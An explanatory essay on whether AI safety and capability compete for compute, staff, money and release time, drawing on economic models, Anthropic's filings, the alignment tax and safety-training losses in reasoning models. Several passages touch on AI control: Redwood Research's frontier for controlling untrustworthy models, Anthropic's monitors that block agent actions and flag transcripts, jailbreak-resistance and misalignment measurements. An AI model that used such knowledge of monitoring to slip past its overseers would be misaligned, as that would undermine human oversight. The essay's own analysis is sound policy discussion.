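# Do AI safety and AI capability compete, and can organisational design separate them?

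## The single-budget claim and the terms it uses

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems work on both capability, which means making the systems able to do more, and safety, which means making them unlikely to cause serious harm. Some people hold that safety and capability draw on a single budget, so that more of one means less of the other. Others hold that they are different properties, and that an organisation can develop both together if it gives each its own money and authority.

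Whether safety and capability compete affects what companies and governments should fund. If they do, a company that adds safety work should expect to fall behind, and a government that requires such work should expect slower progress. If they do not, a government could require every developer to run a separately funded safety division and lose little by it. Companies already act on their own answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for a share offering in 2026. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company commits to no slowdown that its competitors do not share, and warns that it will lose to them unless it automates AI research.

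### Terms

Capability is what an AI system can do (some writers say "potency"), such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. A system's safety is how unlikely it is, as built and used, to cause serious harm, for instance by helping a criminal shut down a hospital's network. Safety research produces knowledge of how to make systems safer, such as how to detect from a model's internal activity that it is preparing an intrusion. Safety measures are the tests, safeguards and delays that a developer applies to a given system, such as running that detector on every request, testing for six weeks before release, or selling only to vetted security firms. Usefulness is the value the developer gets from the system as deployed, which depends on capability, cost, speed and restrictions. Vetting customers does not change the model's capability, but it lowers its usefulness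 because fewer people pay for it.

Safety is an outcome, and a developer's spending on it is an input. If the detector misses most intrusions, the developer has paid for the research and computing time and lost sales, but has gained almost no safety.

The relation between safety and capability also depends on the kind of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists better capabilities among the remedies for harm that a system causes by mistake. With deliberate misuse, greater capability can make a system less safe, because people can misuse only the dangerous capabilities it has. The paper accepts the lack of such capabilities as one ground for arguing that a system is safe.

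### The argument for a single budget

The single-budget claim rests on four premises:

1. A developer produces safety and capability from the same resources: money, chips, skilled staff and time.
2. The total cannot grow at the moment of decision.
3. What the developer spends on one adds nothing to the other.
4. Spending more on either yields more of it.

It follows that a developer who wants more safety must accept less capability, and the reverse.

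The economist Li Gan puts this reasoning into equations in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models a company that divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The three shares must sum to one. In his reference case, capability research takes 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. The model is close to how Anthropic describes itself in a filing Gan quotes, which calls the company's compute "a single, fungible pool".

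In this model, more spending yields more progress, but with diminishing returns. Halving the share for capability research slows it to about 71 percent of its previous pace. In a companion paper with the same technology, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), quadrupling the share for safety research makes safety knowledge build up 1.5 times as fast. Gan assumes these figures for a scenario rather than estimating them from company records.

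Including customers in the equation weakens the argument. A company can take chips for safety research from its paying customers. Capability research then keeps its share, and Gan shows that every level of capability arrives on the same date as before. Safety and capability trade off if getting more of one requires giving up some of the other, all else equal. A shared, fixed pool therefore forces a trade-off only if nothing else in the pool can shrink. A defender could plausibly reply that lost revenue today means fewer chips later, but that is a claim about finance over several years, which the four premises do not include.

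The claim has force in practice because of a further premise, that rivals overtake any developer that gives up capability. Without that premise, a developer could simply accept slower progress. Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, on 24 February. The previous version had committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would no longer be in a position to study safety. It says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for. If it is right, a developer that gives up capability for safety may end up with less of both. That conclusion depends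 on how other companies behave, so data on how one company divides its chips cannot establish it.

### The argument for separation

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Safety and capability are different properties.
2. Safety loses because one decision-maker, whose superiors and investors judge results by capability, controls the resources for both.
3. Giving safety work its own resources and authority would correct this.
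4. The loss of capability would be small or nil.

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes safety from capability using two quantities for each developer. The "capability frontier" is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed, and the "safety range" is the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. To be safe, a developer must keep its capability frontier within its safety range. Both can rise together, and a developer can be in danger at a low level of capability or safe at a high one. Progress in safety widens the range and also makes a given capability easier to reach safely.

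Some measurements are consistent with this view. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one organisation to another. Within organisations, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The averages were close to zero, at −0.14 on a measure of misalignment (acting against the developer's intentions) and +0.26 on a measure of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards).

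This is good evidence that the two are different properties, but much weaker evidence that they do not compete. A developer with more money and better methods can have more of both than a poorer one, just as a rich household can spend more on both food and housing even though the two compete within its budget. Detecting a trade-off would require knowing what a given developer gave up for its safety scores, which a comparison of finished models does not show. The jailbreak test was also too easy to rank 11 of the 22 models against each other, because they refused every harmful request.

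The premises about control rest on ordinary reasoning about jobs and budgets. A manager whose board rewards better models will tend to see a six-week test as a delay. If the same manager sets the testers' budget and decides who keeps a job, the testers have reason to ask for less. The proposed remedy is organisational decoupling, which means giving safety work its own budget, authority, purpose or organisation, so that those responsible for capability do not decide what happens to it.

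Confident statements about the size of the loss are easier to find than measurements. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the cost of safety regulation at no more than 1 to 2 percent of training costs, according to the paraphrase in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. That figure covers compliance with rules, and a long delay before release could cost far more. In Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, the managers of a fund that invests in AI safety companies write that the idea of safety slowing progress "exists only in the heads of a few hyperventilating accelerationists". They have a financial interest in that claim, and it is too strong because some tests and delays are costly.

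### What "fundamentally" can mean

Some people say that safety and capability are "fundamentally" opposed, and others say they are "fundamentally" separate. The word can express claims of three different strengths, and organisational design can address only some of them.

A trade-off could be true by logic, so that no invention or reform would remove it. One such result is easy to prove. Let *A* be the set of all systems a developer could build, and *S* the subset that meets some standard of safety. Every member of *S* is also a member of *A*, so the most capable system in *S* cannot be more capable than the most capable system in *A*:

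max(capability in *S*) ≤ max(capability in *A*)

A safety standard can therefore never raise the ceiling on capability. But the two sides of the inequality are equal whenever the most capable system is safe, and the inequality does not show how large the gap is otherwise. Panigrahy and Sharan derived a stronger result in 2025, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises. Under their strict definitions, a safe and trusted system cannot match human capability on every task. However, they define safety as never making a false claim, and most false claims do no serious harm, so the theorem has little bearing on safety in the sense of a low likelihood of serious harm.

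Alternatively, the trade-off could be true only of present techniques. Shah and colleagues would ideally delete dangerous capabilities from a model, but they report that methods for doing so remain elusive and may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. Better methods could remove this trade-off, or even make safety work increase capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that unsolved safety problems may hold capability back, because nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research or in products. If so, the premise that safety spending adds nothing to capability is false for at least some safety work.

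The weakest claim is that the trade-off holds under present incentives. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition gives developers reason to direct people and AI systems toward capability and fending off adversaries, which leaves less labour for safety research. In this version of the claim, safety labour is scarce because of what the developer's leaders and investors reward, so new rules or a different division of authority could change that without any technical advance.

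If safety and capability compete as a matter of logic, reorganising a company cannot change that. If they compete because of present techniques, reorganising can help only indirectly, by protecting research that might improve those techniques. It directly changes incentives, so the case for separation is strongest if incentives are the main reason that safety loses to capability.

### The frontier of possibilities

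Economists describe trade-offs with a frontier of possibilities, here the set of best available combinations of safety and capability, given present methods and resources. (Carlsmith's "capability frontier" is something else, a single level of capability.)

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute to divide between capability research and safety work. Its capability score is ten times the square root of the units used for capability research, and its safety score is ten times the square root of the units used for safety work that achieves something. The numbers are invented, and the square roots represent diminishing returns.

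| Situation | Units for capability | Units for effective safety work | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 units wasted | 64 | 9 | 80 | 30 |
| Waste removed and the units shared out | 81 | 19 | 90 | 44 |
| No waste, more weight on safety | 64 | 36 | 80 | 60 |
| No waste, still more weight on safety | 36 | 64 | 60 | 80 |
| Safety methods four times as efficient | 81 | 19 | 90 | 87 |
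| 125 units in place of 100 | 81 | 44 | 90 | 66 |

A developer that spends 27 units on tests whose results nobody reads is inside the frontier. If it ends those tests and divides the units between capability and safety, its capability score rises from 80 to 90 and its safety score from 30 to 44. The single-budget claim holds exactly for a developer that wastes nothing and scores 80 on capability and 60 on safety. To raise its safety score to 80, it must let its capability score fall to 60. It can raise one score without lowering the other only through better methods or more resources, both of which move the frontier outward.

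Much of the dispute is therefore about how often real developers are inside the frontier. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, gives one reason to expect that some are. It first considers a developer that takes the risks seriously but is under pressure from a competitor. This developer picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness they sacrifice, which puts it on the frontier. A developer that acts to satisfy regulators, the public or its own poorly informed staff will pick whatever satisfies them, and its choice will depend much less on how much safety a measure really provides. It may then give up a lot of usefulness for little safety.

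Redwood Research draws its frontier between safety and usefulness. One of its definitions of usefulness is the developer's speed of progress, compared with what it would be if the developer ignored the risk from its own systems' actions. Under that definition, a safety measure might be equivalent to a 20 percent slowdown. The choice of axis can change whether a measure appears to involve a trade-off. Restricting a model to vetted customers trades usefulness for safety on Redwood's frontier, but on a graph of safety against capability it appears to add safety with no loss. The size of the alignment tax, which is the extra resources an aligned system needs or the performance it loses compared with a similar unaligned one, also depends on what one counts.

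### Two axes and one budget

Plotting safety and capability on separate axes treats them as different properties but doesn't settle whether they compete for money. The essay *Safety tax functions* plots them this way and measures both in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months. A "10% safety tax" then means spending a tenth as much on safety as on capability, so a developer with $1.1 billion would put $1 billion into capability and $100 million into safety. Doubling the rate to 20% with the same total would move about $83 million from capability to safety, leaving about $917 million for capability and $183 million for safety, even though the two are still on separate axes.

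*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and colleagues, 2023) models the two questions separately. Each developer divides one input between safety and performance, which have separate production functions. Another parameter, θ (theta), sets how much an increase in performance raises the cost of safety. If θ is 0.5, a 10 percent rise in performance lowers safety by about 5 percent for the same safety spending. If θ is zero, performance does not affect the cost of safety, but the developer must still divide the one input.

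Safety and capability can be different properties and still share a company's resources. Guaranteeing a safety division $100 million would protect that money from managers who preferred to spend it elsewhere, but the company would still have $1.1 billion in total. Whether the guarantee reduced capability would depend on what the company had been spending the $100 million on before.

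## Competition for money, compute and time

A chip running a safety experiment cannot process a customer's request or test a new training method at the same time. Compute is therefore the natural place to test the first two premises of the single-budget claim, that safety and capability use the same resources and that the total is fixed when the decision is made. Money, staff and calendar time behave differently from chips.

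### Who gives up the chips

Gan writes the three-way division of compute as

x + s + i = 1

Here *x*, *s* and *i* are the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers, and they start at 50, 5 and 45 percent. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses (an elasticity of 1/2).

Suppose the company doubles safety's share from 5 to 10 percent. If the five points come from capability research, its share falls from 50 to 45 percent and its pace falls to

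√(45/50) ≈ 0.95

or about 95 percent of what it would have been. If the five points come from customers, capability research keeps its pace, and customers lose about 6 percent of the value of their service, because the model also values service by the square root of the compute behind it.

The 5 percent slowdown adds little calendar time. Gan's scenario lasts 18 months, from when AI automates coding to when it outperforms top experts, and the company's total compute doubles every six months. His formula for arrival dates implies that a steady cut from 50 to 45 percent delays the end by about 18 days. Without growth in compute, the same cut would delay it by almost a month. The delay is shorter with growth because the slowed company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

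Gan assumes the elasticity, but Tadepalli (2026) uses a similar figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, where software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. An exponent of 0.45 also gives a pace of about 95 percent after the five-point transfer. Both figures are assumptions, however, and a much higher elasticity would make the loss larger.

Gan then considers who should give up the chips, taking the position of a regulator who wants to reduce the risk that humans lose control of AI with the least loss of service to customers. Slowing capability research also harms customers, because it delays both better models and the chips that capability research would otherwise release after 18 months, when it has nothing left to develop. If customers can use all those chips as soon as they are released, each month of delay means a large loss of service, and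 taking chips from customers now does less harm. If the freed chips suit training but not customers, delay does little harm beyond the later arrival of better models, and capability research should give up chips as well.

In the scenario, taking a chip from capability research also removes 25 percent more risk than taking one from customers. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level arrives, although it also means more months spent at that level. The table combines this difference in risk with the loss of services, using Gan's index units.

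| Customers' share of compute afterwards | Risk removed per unit of lost services, chips from capability research | Risk removed per unit of lost services, chips from customers | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.062 | 0.084 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.111 | 0.084 | Capability research |

The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent.

Gan's main results start from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if development runs at full speed. If customers give up 11.5 percent of their services over the 18 months, keeping safety research at a steady share of about 15 percent of compute lowers that to 58 percent, and concentrating the safety work early lowers it to 51 percent. The early schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point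 in capability. If the starting risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. None of this delays any capability. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. If customers give up six times as much, cutting capability research as well lowers risk from 30 percent to 21 percent if they can use all the freed chips, and to 14.5 percent if they can use none.

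These results describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, based on his reading of another of the AI Futures Project's judgments. The model therefore cannot be evidence that safety research works. The answer about who should give up compute also depends on how quickly the value of services rises with compute. If it rises with the fourth root instead of the square root, capability research should contribute in every case, and if it rises with the power 3/4, customers should give up compute in every case. The arithmetic of three users still holds because it requires no estimate of risk.

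### What Anthropic's accounts show

In passages highlighted by Gan, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its share offering, states that demand for the company's single pool of compute has historically exceeded capacity. Paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent in that half-year therefore went to other uses, including free users, internal work and research.

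Customers are therefore a third user of compute, but their share is much smaller than in Gan's reference case, and this changes his answer. When capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, a cut of one point slows it so little that taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however many chips customers could use later. Judging by the 2026 accounts, this company's research share seems to be above 64 percent, although accounting for free users and internal work might bring it below. Compute for safety could in principle come from the customers' share, but a regulator following Gan's rule would probably take it from this company's capability research.

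Gan infers from the filing that Anthropic sells less computing than customers would buy in order to keep chips for research. If so, the company values a chip in research above the revenue the chip would earn, and it might choose to take chips for safety from customers rather than from other research.

The filing is less informative about safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its investors' returns against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. But it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so investors cannot tell from the accounts how much goes to safety research. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

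Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures safety's share of the company's research compute. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, safety research took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Within the part of that research and development that AI itself carried out, safety's share was about 12 percent. Anthropic regards the figures as conservative because they leave out work that advances safety and capability together, and the compute for classifiers, which are models that screen requests for misuse. It adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute understates the effort.

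The percentage gives only a rough sense of scale, because it comes from one week of best-effort labels and a single large training run could change it. If research used all of the 73 percent, safety research would have had about 4 percent of the company's total compute, close to the 5 percent that Gan assumed. The next table applies his elasticity to larger shares. It assumes that every extra chip comes from capability research and that all research compute outside safety counts as capability research.

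| Safety's share of research compute | Pace of capability research, compared with a 6% share |
|---|---|
| 6% | 100% |
| 12% | 97% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 33% | 84% |
| 50% | 73% |

Doubling safety's share would cost about 3 percent of the pace. At present levels, then, compute gives a developer only a weak reason to hold safety research down. The cost is more serious at a third of research compute. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least that fraction of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. (OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent covered only the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.)

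Outsiders would have trouble checking any such share. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, publish the split about every two weeks and submit it to an auditor. They count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even when it also helps safety. In their invented example, capability research takes 64 percent of compute, while other research and misuse classifiers take 4 percent each. They argue that strict auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of total compute, an auditor could confirm a large shift, such as a cut in capability research from 66 to 20 percent, but could miss a doubling of either 4 percent share.

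Anthropic expects that its own figures would change if developers agreed to slow down together. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the company discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting how much compute AI research agents may use.

### Staff

Safety research could use few chips and many people, and there is less public information about people than about chips. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used a language model to identify safety research by title among 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share of publications fell markedly over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. Readers pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a second website, which Finke's program did not search, so its share looks too small. They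 also pointed out that all three companies keep private most of the research that improves their best models, which makes safety's share look too large. Finke calls the link between publications and the real division of effort dubious.

The equation Tadepalli uses gives labour slightly more weight than compute. It implies that moving a tenth of the capability researchers to safety would slow capability progress to about 94 percent of its former pace, and that moving a tenth of the chips as well would slow it to 90 percent. The equation treats researchers as interchangeable, but many are not. A company that hires safety specialists who would never have worked on training models loses only their salaries. To that extent, safety and capability compete less for staff than for chips.

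Automation is changing this. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means the model does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. An AI agent can move from capability research to safety research as soon as someone changes its instructions, and it runs on the same chips as everything else. As agents do more of the research, a company's labour becomes more like its compute, and the first premise becomes more accurate.

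### How much safety work is enough

A share of 6 percent could be generous or far too low, depending on how hard it is to make the systems safe. A safety tax function gives the amount of safety work needed to keep risk at an acceptable level for each amount invested in capability, and so shows how that requirement changes as a technology develops.

For some technologies, the amount of safety work needed levels off as capability grows. Once builders had fire-resistant materials, for example, they could use them in much larger buildings than anyone had originally planned. In other fields, such as computer security, the work keeps growing because new systems keep opening new routes of attack. Suppose a technology has received $1 billion of capability investment and needs $100 million of safety work, a tax of 10 percent. If the safety work has levelled off, it still needs about $100 million when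 capability investment reaches $10 billion, and the tax falls to 1 percent. If the safety work grows in proportion to capability, it needs $1 billion and the tax stays at 10 percent. If it grows faster than capability, it takes a rising share of the budget, and the competition for resources gets worse each year.

Unlike buildings, AI increasingly does the research on itself. The share of resources that safety needs to keep up with capability will rise if automation speeds up capability research more, and fall if it speeds up safety research more. Capability research may well gain first, because it has clearer scores for an agent to improve, whereas judging a safety method can require an understanding that no simple score captures. Anthropic's figure of 12 percent for AI-run research suggests that its safety researchers use agents heavily, but the figure measures compute and doesn't show how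 many problems the agents solved.

One plausible view is that the tax will peak when AI is mildly to moderately more capable than humans. Weaker systems have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and by the time much stronger ones exist, developers will have worked out many of the methods they need. If so, a company that has enough resources for today's safety work might still not have enough at the peak.

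Gan's scenario favours spending on safety early rather than saving that spending for later. This result depends on his baseline assumptions that knowledge gained on weaker systems keeps its full value for stronger ones, and that a month of safety research is as productive at the start as at the end. He shows that the advice to put safety before customers early on can reverse only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the 18 months. In his scenario, capability research gets a tenfold gain from better AI. If safety research gained as much, holding some compute back for later could be the better plan.

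### Release time

Scott Alexander puts the cost of complying with safety regulation at 1 to 2 percent of training costs at most, or $10 million to $20 million for a $1 billion training run. This excludes the revenue a developer loses while it waits to sell a model.

Delaying a release can easily cost more than the compliance bill. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or roughly $180 million a day. If holding back a new model cost the company a tenth of its revenue for as long as the delay lasted, each day would cost about $18 million, as much as the whole compliance bill. Even at a hundredth of revenue, a six-week delay would cost about $77 million. Both fractions are invented, but they show why an estimate that leaves out delay can miss most of the cost.

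For this reason, some people think safety and capability compete for release time more than for compute. A company can order more chips, but it cannot add a month before a rival's launch. The second premise, that the total cannot grow, fits time better than any other resource a developer uses. Gan's scenario allows at most 12 months of delay, based on the judgment that a rival would need about a year to catch up. A six-week test of one model uses up more than a tenth of that lead if all work stops during the test. Moving five percentage points of compute to safety for 18 months uses up 18 days. Anthropic has already given up some time for safety. Gan reports that the company said in its registration statement that it had delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace.

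But a delayed release need not delay development. While customers wait, the company can train the next model and let its own researchers use the finished one. It loses sales, but its capability progresses as before. Testing starts to slow that progress when it is also required before internal use, and this delay matters more as AI does more of the research. A rule that requires tests only before public release would slow capability progress much less, but it would do nothing about dangers that arise inside the company.

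When developers say that their safety work takes no extra time, a common reply is that such work may change little. If the company fixes the launch date before the test results arrive, the test can produce a report but cannot affect the launch. This is a good objection to tests whose failure would not change the company's plans.

The argument that safety competes with capability is much weaker for safety measures that run while a system is in use. In August 2026, according to IT之家, Anthropic's monitors examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or at least 20,000 actions. This monitoring did not delay any release. The count does not measure how many blocked actions would have done harm. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer checking, and people read about 50 of them. Human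 attention seems to be the scarcest resource in that process.

Delay alone does not bring safety. Gan separates the risk of each step up in capability from the risk that accrues every month at a given level. Going more slowly adds months of the second risk, so it helps only if people learn enough about safety in the meantime. In his model, if people learn nothing from safety research, moving compute to it from capability research increases the total risk. A developer therefore gains very little from delaying a release for six weeks if it assigns no one to use the time.

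### Whether the total is fixed

The total that AI companies spend on compute is not fixed over a year or more. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

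Growth makes the competition easier to manage but does not remove it. A company with 100 units of compute might use 50 for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. If it will have 200 units in six months, it can raise these to 95, 15 and 90 without reducing any of them. Capability research would have had 100 units under the old shares, so the extra safety work leaves it with 5 fewer units and slows it by about 2.5 percent under Gan's elasticity. A manager will probably find it easier to give up part of an increase than chips already in use, so a growing company has a good opportunity to expand its safety work.

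The second premise is close to true for chips within a single quarter, because Anthropic buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the registration statement, while Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Money is far less tight at the moment. By Mowshowitz's account, the company has raised $141 billion, still holds $131 billion and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. At its current rate of spending, six percent of research compute would cost it under $2 billion a year, and it could afford to double that share if it could get the chips.

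The scarce resource could quickly change from compute to money. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must honour its compute commitments while its customers can leave at any time. If many left, it would have idle chips and shrinking margins. Safety researchers might then get all the compute they asked for but have to compete for the money to pay their salaries.

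Safety work could also increase a company's total resources if a reputation for safety attracted customers and investors. Anthropic's legal commitment to responsible development has not prevented it from raising capital, but it may not have helped, since investors may simply have wanted a share in a company with very capable models. Customers seem to care a great deal about capability. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company and attributes largely to how its models compared with those of its rivals.

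The clearest case of a customer lost over safety is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. The contract itself was worth up to $200 million, just over 1 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter. Within days, Claude's app topped Apple's US chart of free downloads.

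Anthropic therefore lost one large customer in the dispute and probably gained many small ones, though nobody knows how many came because of the restrictions rather than the publicity. The restrictions required hardly any compute and delayed no release, and customers who admire a company for refusing a military contract might not wait six months for its next model.

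## What safety measures cost a model in performance

A safety measure that takes little computing power and doesn't delay a release can still make a model worse. Training a mid-sized open model to refuse harmful requests can take about ten minutes, but it can also nearly halve the model's mathematics score. A filter that blocks dangerous answers also blocks some harmless ones, and it costs the developer money to run.

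These losses are part of the alignment tax. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed the idea, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, popularised the term. If the tax is zero, the aligned system does everything as well as the unaligned one and costs no more. If the tax is infinite, developers know how to build the unsafe system, but no amount of extra time or money would give them a safe one with the same abilities. Even then, if the best safe system could do useful safety research, developers might use it to find ways of lowering the tax.

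People use the word "tax" for several losses that have little in common.

| What the developer or user loses | Example |
|---|---|
| Ability | After safety training, the model solves fewer mathematics problems |
| Speed or money | A filter adds to the computing that each answer needs |
| Harmless answers | The model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program |
| Harmful answers | The model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent |

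The training is meant to make the model refuse to help with the nerve agent, so it makes little sense to count that refusal as a loss in performance. The other losses are real, and developers reduce them in different ways.

### The argument from logic

One short argument that safety must always reduce performance is that, for almost any goal and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another agent that achieves more of it unsafely. If so, developers who want better results have a reason to build unsafe systems, and must give up some of those results to get safety.

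The argument that safety and capability compete is sound in one respect. A safety standard can never raise an agent's maximum capability, because an unsafe agent can do everything a safe one can. If a hospital asks for help raising money, for example, a safe agent can write grant applications and phone donors, while an unsafe agent can do both and also break into bank accounts.

But the argument holds only if the unsafe agent does strictly better, which is true only for some goals. There is always more money to raise, but an agent that sorts a list of names cannot do better than sorting it correctly, even with access to other people's computers. The argument also leaves safety out of the goal, whereas Shah and colleagues point out that safety is an aspect of performance, because nobody wants an unsafe agent. The hospital would have to return the stolen money, and by the hospital's own standards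 the agent that stole it did worse.

Any gap between the best possible system and the best safe system may be small or large, and only measurement can show which. Suppose the best possible system could complete 1,000 tasks of some kind, the best safe system could complete 990, and a developer's present model completes 600 and is unsafe in some respects. The argument holds, but the best safe system completes only 1 percent fewer tasks than the best possible one, and the developer can improve both safety and capability for a long time before reaching that limit. If the best safe system could complete only 300, the argument would still hold, but the developer would have to give up half of the tasks its model already completes to make it safe.

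Measurements on today's models may not settle the matter either. One response to the argument is that almost every agent below some level of capability is safe, because it cannot do much damage, and that above that level the share of agents that are dangerous grows with capability. If this is right, a small performance loss from safety measures in a weak model is poor evidence that the loss would be small in a much stronger one.

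### Trade-offs that a developer can adjust

Another argument is that many of the choices developers make when they build and run a system trade some capability for safety. For example, a system that must wait for a person to understand and approve its plan works more slowly than one that acts at once, and it can never carry out a plan that people are unable to understand. Similarly, limiting a system's access to money, extra computers and the internet reduces the damage its failures can do, but also limits what it can accomplish.

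Human review slows a system proportionally more as the system gets faster. If an agent works for an hour between important decisions and each review takes 15 minutes, it works at 80 percent of the speed it would have without review. If a later version does the same work in six minutes and each review still takes 15, it works at only 29 percent of its speed without review.

Some testing improves capability by showing the developer what does not work. A developer that cared only about capability would still do a certain amount of testing, and only testing beyond that amount involves a trade-off.

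According to this argument, dials of this kind are inevitable, so it is a mistake to reject a safety proposal merely because it has one. It is more useful to ask how much the safe setting reduces performance and how to make that reduction smaller.

One reply is that governments need safety measures whose settings outsiders can check more than they need measures that barely reduce performance. Nobody can enforce a rule without detecting violations, and selfish developers will complain about any rule, however small the burden. A counterargument is that the burden also affects compliance. More people will evade a tax of 80 percent than one of 0.1 percent, and no enforcement is perfect. Both points seem right, and they can favour different measures. Requiring human approval of every important action is burdensome, but it can leave records for an auditor. A change in training may impose very little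 burden but be hard for anyone outside the company to verify.

Human review may also reduce performance less than the example of the waiting agent implies. Shah and colleagues note that current agents are unreliable enough to need frequent checks by their users anyway, so gaining the safety benefit requires almost no extra sacrifice in performance. They expect a trade-off once agents are so reliable that users would rather leave them alone. Even then, they argue, developers could confine AI systems to well-defined tasks without losing much value, because work such as finding cures for diseases requires deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. A self-driving car, for example, does all the driving while its passenger chooses the destination and can stop it at any time. This argument is persuasive for medical research but less so for defending a computer network, where the attacker may have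 finished before anyone has read the proposed response.

### Losses of ability

OpenAI measured an early alignment tax in 2022 on InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that it had trained further on human ratings of answers. People preferred the new model's answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI then mixed some of GPT-3's original kind of training text into the later training. This repaired most of the damage, although the model still trailed GPT-3 in translation and on some reading tests. Much of this training taught the model to follow instructions, so it is only weak evidence about the cost of safety. (Anthropic reported in the same year that similar training raised its larger models' scores on some tests, and called such gains "alignment bonuses".)

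The losses were much larger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary model to reason, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two sets of training data, one with a short, fixed piece of thinking followed by a refusal and the other with long reasoning. They then tested the model on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

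| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals removed almost all of the model's harmful answers on the safety test, but it destroyed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added. Training on data with long reasoning did much less damage but removed only about half of the harmful answers. On LIMO32B, another reasoning model, the same long-reasoning data lowered the science score from 49.5 to 41.4 percent without reducing harmful answers, which went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

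Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable if a developer trains for reasoning first and for safety afterwards. Their experiment is too crude to support that conclusion. The safety training contained no mathematics or science to keep those skills in use, and every example in the first data set taught the model to think briefly and refuse. Later studies changed the method and found much smaller losses.

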